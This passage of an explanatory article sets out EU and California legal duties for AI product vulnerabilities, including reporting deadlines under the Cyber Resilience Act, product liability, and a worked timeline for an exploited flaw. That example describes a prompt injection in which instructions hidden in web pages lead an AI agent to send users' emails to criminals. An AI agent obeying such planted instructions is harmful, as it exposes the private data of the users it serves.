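Manufacturers' reporting duties took effect first. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of having a fix or workaround. The reports go to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and to a national incident response team. A vulnerability is "actively exploited" if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission.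 For severe security incidents, the first two deadlines are the same, and the final report is due within a month of the fuller notification. These duties also cover products already on the market.

The manufacturer must also tell affected users and, where necessary, explain how they can protect themselves. The regulation sets no deadline in hours for this, but the authorities may inform users directly if the manufacturer is too slow.

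Most of the other duties apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to maintain a coordinated disclosure policy, give researchers a contact address, fix vulnerabilities without delay and supply free security updates, normally for at least five years. Once an update is available, they must publish a description of the vulnerability, its severity and the products it affects. They may delay publication until users have had a chance to install the update, if they can justify the delay. Silent fixes like those in the coding agents would then be much harder to defend.

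A company that breaks these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. However, the article on fines also applies only from December 2027, so for its first 15 months the reporting duty carries no fine under the regulation.

### Whether a hosted chatbot or agent is covered

The regulation applies most clearly to AI products that people install. OpenAI's Atlas is a browser, and the regulation lists browsers among the "important" products that face stricter checks. A coding tool such as Claude Code is software that runs on a developer's own machine.

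The model behind such a product usually runs on the company's servers. The regulation treats remote data processing as part of the product if the product needs it to perform one of its functions and the manufacturer designed it or is responsible for it. A chatbot's phone app can do very little without the model, so a flaw on the server would probably count as a flaw in the app.

A chatbot that people use only through a website is probably outside the regulation, because the company has not supplied them with a product. It may fall under the EU's separate rules for cloud services. Most large AI companies offer both an app and a website, often connected to the same servers, so a company might have to report a flaw because of the app even if every victim had used the website. EU courts have apparently not yet ruled on these questions.

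The regulation's definition of a vulnerability also makes it harder to dismiss a report as "by design" than it is under many company policies. The definition covers any weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, whether or not the manufacturer knows how to fix it. A prompt injection that leaks email easily fits this definition, but it is less clear that a jailbreak affecting only the user's own session does.

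### The revised Product Liability Directive

Another EU law, the revised Product Liability Directive, sets out when a manufacturer must compensate a person harmed by its product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The 1985 rules still apply to earlier products. The new directive explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether people install it or use it online. A chatbot not covered by the Cyber Resilience Act can therefore still fall under this directive.

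A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including how the company presented the product. A launch post that compares an agent to a trustworthy, security-aware colleague could raise the safety that people are entitled to expect. The vagueness of such a comparison protects the company in an American fraud case, but it would help less here because the injured person has to show that the product was less safe than people were entitled to expect, not that the statement was false.

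A warning can lower expectations, but under the directive's preamble, warnings alone don't make an otherwise defective product safe. OpenAI's statement that prompt injection may never be fully solved would therefore not be a complete defence. It could even deprive the company of a defence available in most member states, where a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. A company that has published a warning about the defect would find that hard to prove.

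A manufacturer is normally not liable for a defect that probably didn't exist when it sold the product, but under the new directive it loses that defence if the defect is due to a lack of security updates that it could have supplied. It also can't exclude its liability through its terms of service, or reduce it because a hacker contributed to the damage.

The directive's main limit is the kind of harm it covers. People can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and the destruction or corruption of data they don't use for work. They can't claim under it just because someone read their private email. A family might have a claim if a hijacked agent deleted their photographs, but most of the flaws in the case records leaked data without destroying it.

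### One exploited flaw under both sets of laws

Suppose a large frontier developer, whose main EU office is in Dublin, sells an AI agent as a desktop app. At 9 a.m. on Monday 11 January 2027, its engineers find that criminals have been hiding instructions in web pages, and that the agent has followed these instructions and sent the criminals some users' emails. The company releases a fix on 21 January.

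| Latest time | What the company must do | Who must be told | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 January, 9 a.m. | Warn that criminals are exploiting a flaw | Ireland's incident response team and ENISA | Cyber Resilience Act |
| 14 January, 9 a.m. | Describe the flaw, the attack and any protective steps in general terms | The same | Cyber Resilience Act |
| 14 January, 9 a.m. | Report the leak of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | Ireland's data protection authority | The EU's data protection law, the GDPR |
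| No fixed hour | Explain the flaw and how to limit the damage | Affected users | Cyber Resilience Act; also the GDPR if the risk to them is high |
| 4 February | Give the severity, the impact and details of the fix | Ireland's incident response team and ENISA | Cyber Resilience Act |
| 10 February | Send a breach notice, if the emails contained protected data such as medical details | Affected Californians | California's data breach law |

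SB 53 is not in the table because it requires nothing in this case. If the hijacked agent had instead disrupted a hospital's computers and a patient had died, the company would probably have had to report a loss of control to California's Office of Emergency Services by 26 January. If more patients were in imminent danger, it would probably also have had to report to another authority within 24 hours.

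California's older breach law does more for customers in this example, because it requires a notice with set headings, including what happened, what information was involved and what the reader can do. But it covers only certain kinds of personal data, so California law might not require the company to notify a user whose ordinary correspondence leaked.

The company can still tell reporters that "the issue has been fixed and no customers were affected", but by then it will have told at least two European authorities something different, and they can compare the statements.

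If a researcher found the flaw before any criminal used it, as apparently happened with EchoLeak, the company would not have to report it as an exploited vulnerability in January 2027. Until December 2027, the company could choose whether to tell users about the flaw. From then on, it would have to publish the flaw once it had a fix.

### The case for and against fixed duties

Fixed duties produce comparable facts. If every manufacturer must report when it learned of an exploited flaw and when it had a fix, regulators can work out which companies are slow. Project Zero's voluntary deadlines let outsiders do this for some ordinary software. The duties also apply to companies that promise nothing. The FTC could quote Nomad's security claims against it, but would have had only an unfairness case against a company with equally poor security that had not made such claims. The Maryland breach notices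 offer some evidence that such rules work.

Ziosi, Singer and colleagues (2026) say in *Trust but Verify* that disclosures also help legislators by giving them evidence for later laws. But they think California needs to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. At present, most of these facts reach only officials. Customers would gain much more from the comparison if authorities published response times by company.

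One objection to a 24-hour reporting deadline is that a company knows very little by then. OpenAI needed a week to realise that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. A hurried report may be wrong, and writing it takes engineers away from repairing the product. The Cyber Resilience Act partly addresses this by requiring few details at first and more later, and SB 53 lets companies amend their reports. A wrong early report to officials also does less damage than a wrong press release.

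The risk of helping attackers is more serious. A government database of exploited flaws, some still unfixed, would be valuable to criminals and spies. Dozens of security experts made this argument in an open letter in 2023, while the EU was negotiating the regulation. They also feared that governments would use the reports for surveillance. The final text allows the receiving authority, on security grounds, to delay passing a report to other countries, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

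Penalties for false statements could also make companies more guarded. Commenters on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discussed whether the law's ban on false statements would discourage developers from talking about catastrophic risk at all. The post's author replied that the ban does more good than harm as long as companies must also publish reasonably detailed information about that risk, which SB 53 probably requires. This argument doesn't apply to ordinary product flaws, because SB 53 doesn't require companies to disclose them.

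The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* defends the law's limits by arguing that disclosure rules leave developers freer to experiment than fixed technical requirements would. This is a good reason not to dictate how a company must defend its agent against prompt injection, but a weaker reason to exempt the company from reporting that someone has exploited the agent, since a company that has to report can still choose its own defences.

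The deadlines in the reporting laws start when the company discovers the incident or learns of the exploitation, so a company that keeps few logs may never have anything to report. More categories or shorter deadlines would not fix this weakness. The Product Liability Directive includes a partial remedy, because a court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and presume that the product was defective if it doesn't. That helps only people who have suffered the kinds of damage the directive covers and who suspect the product.
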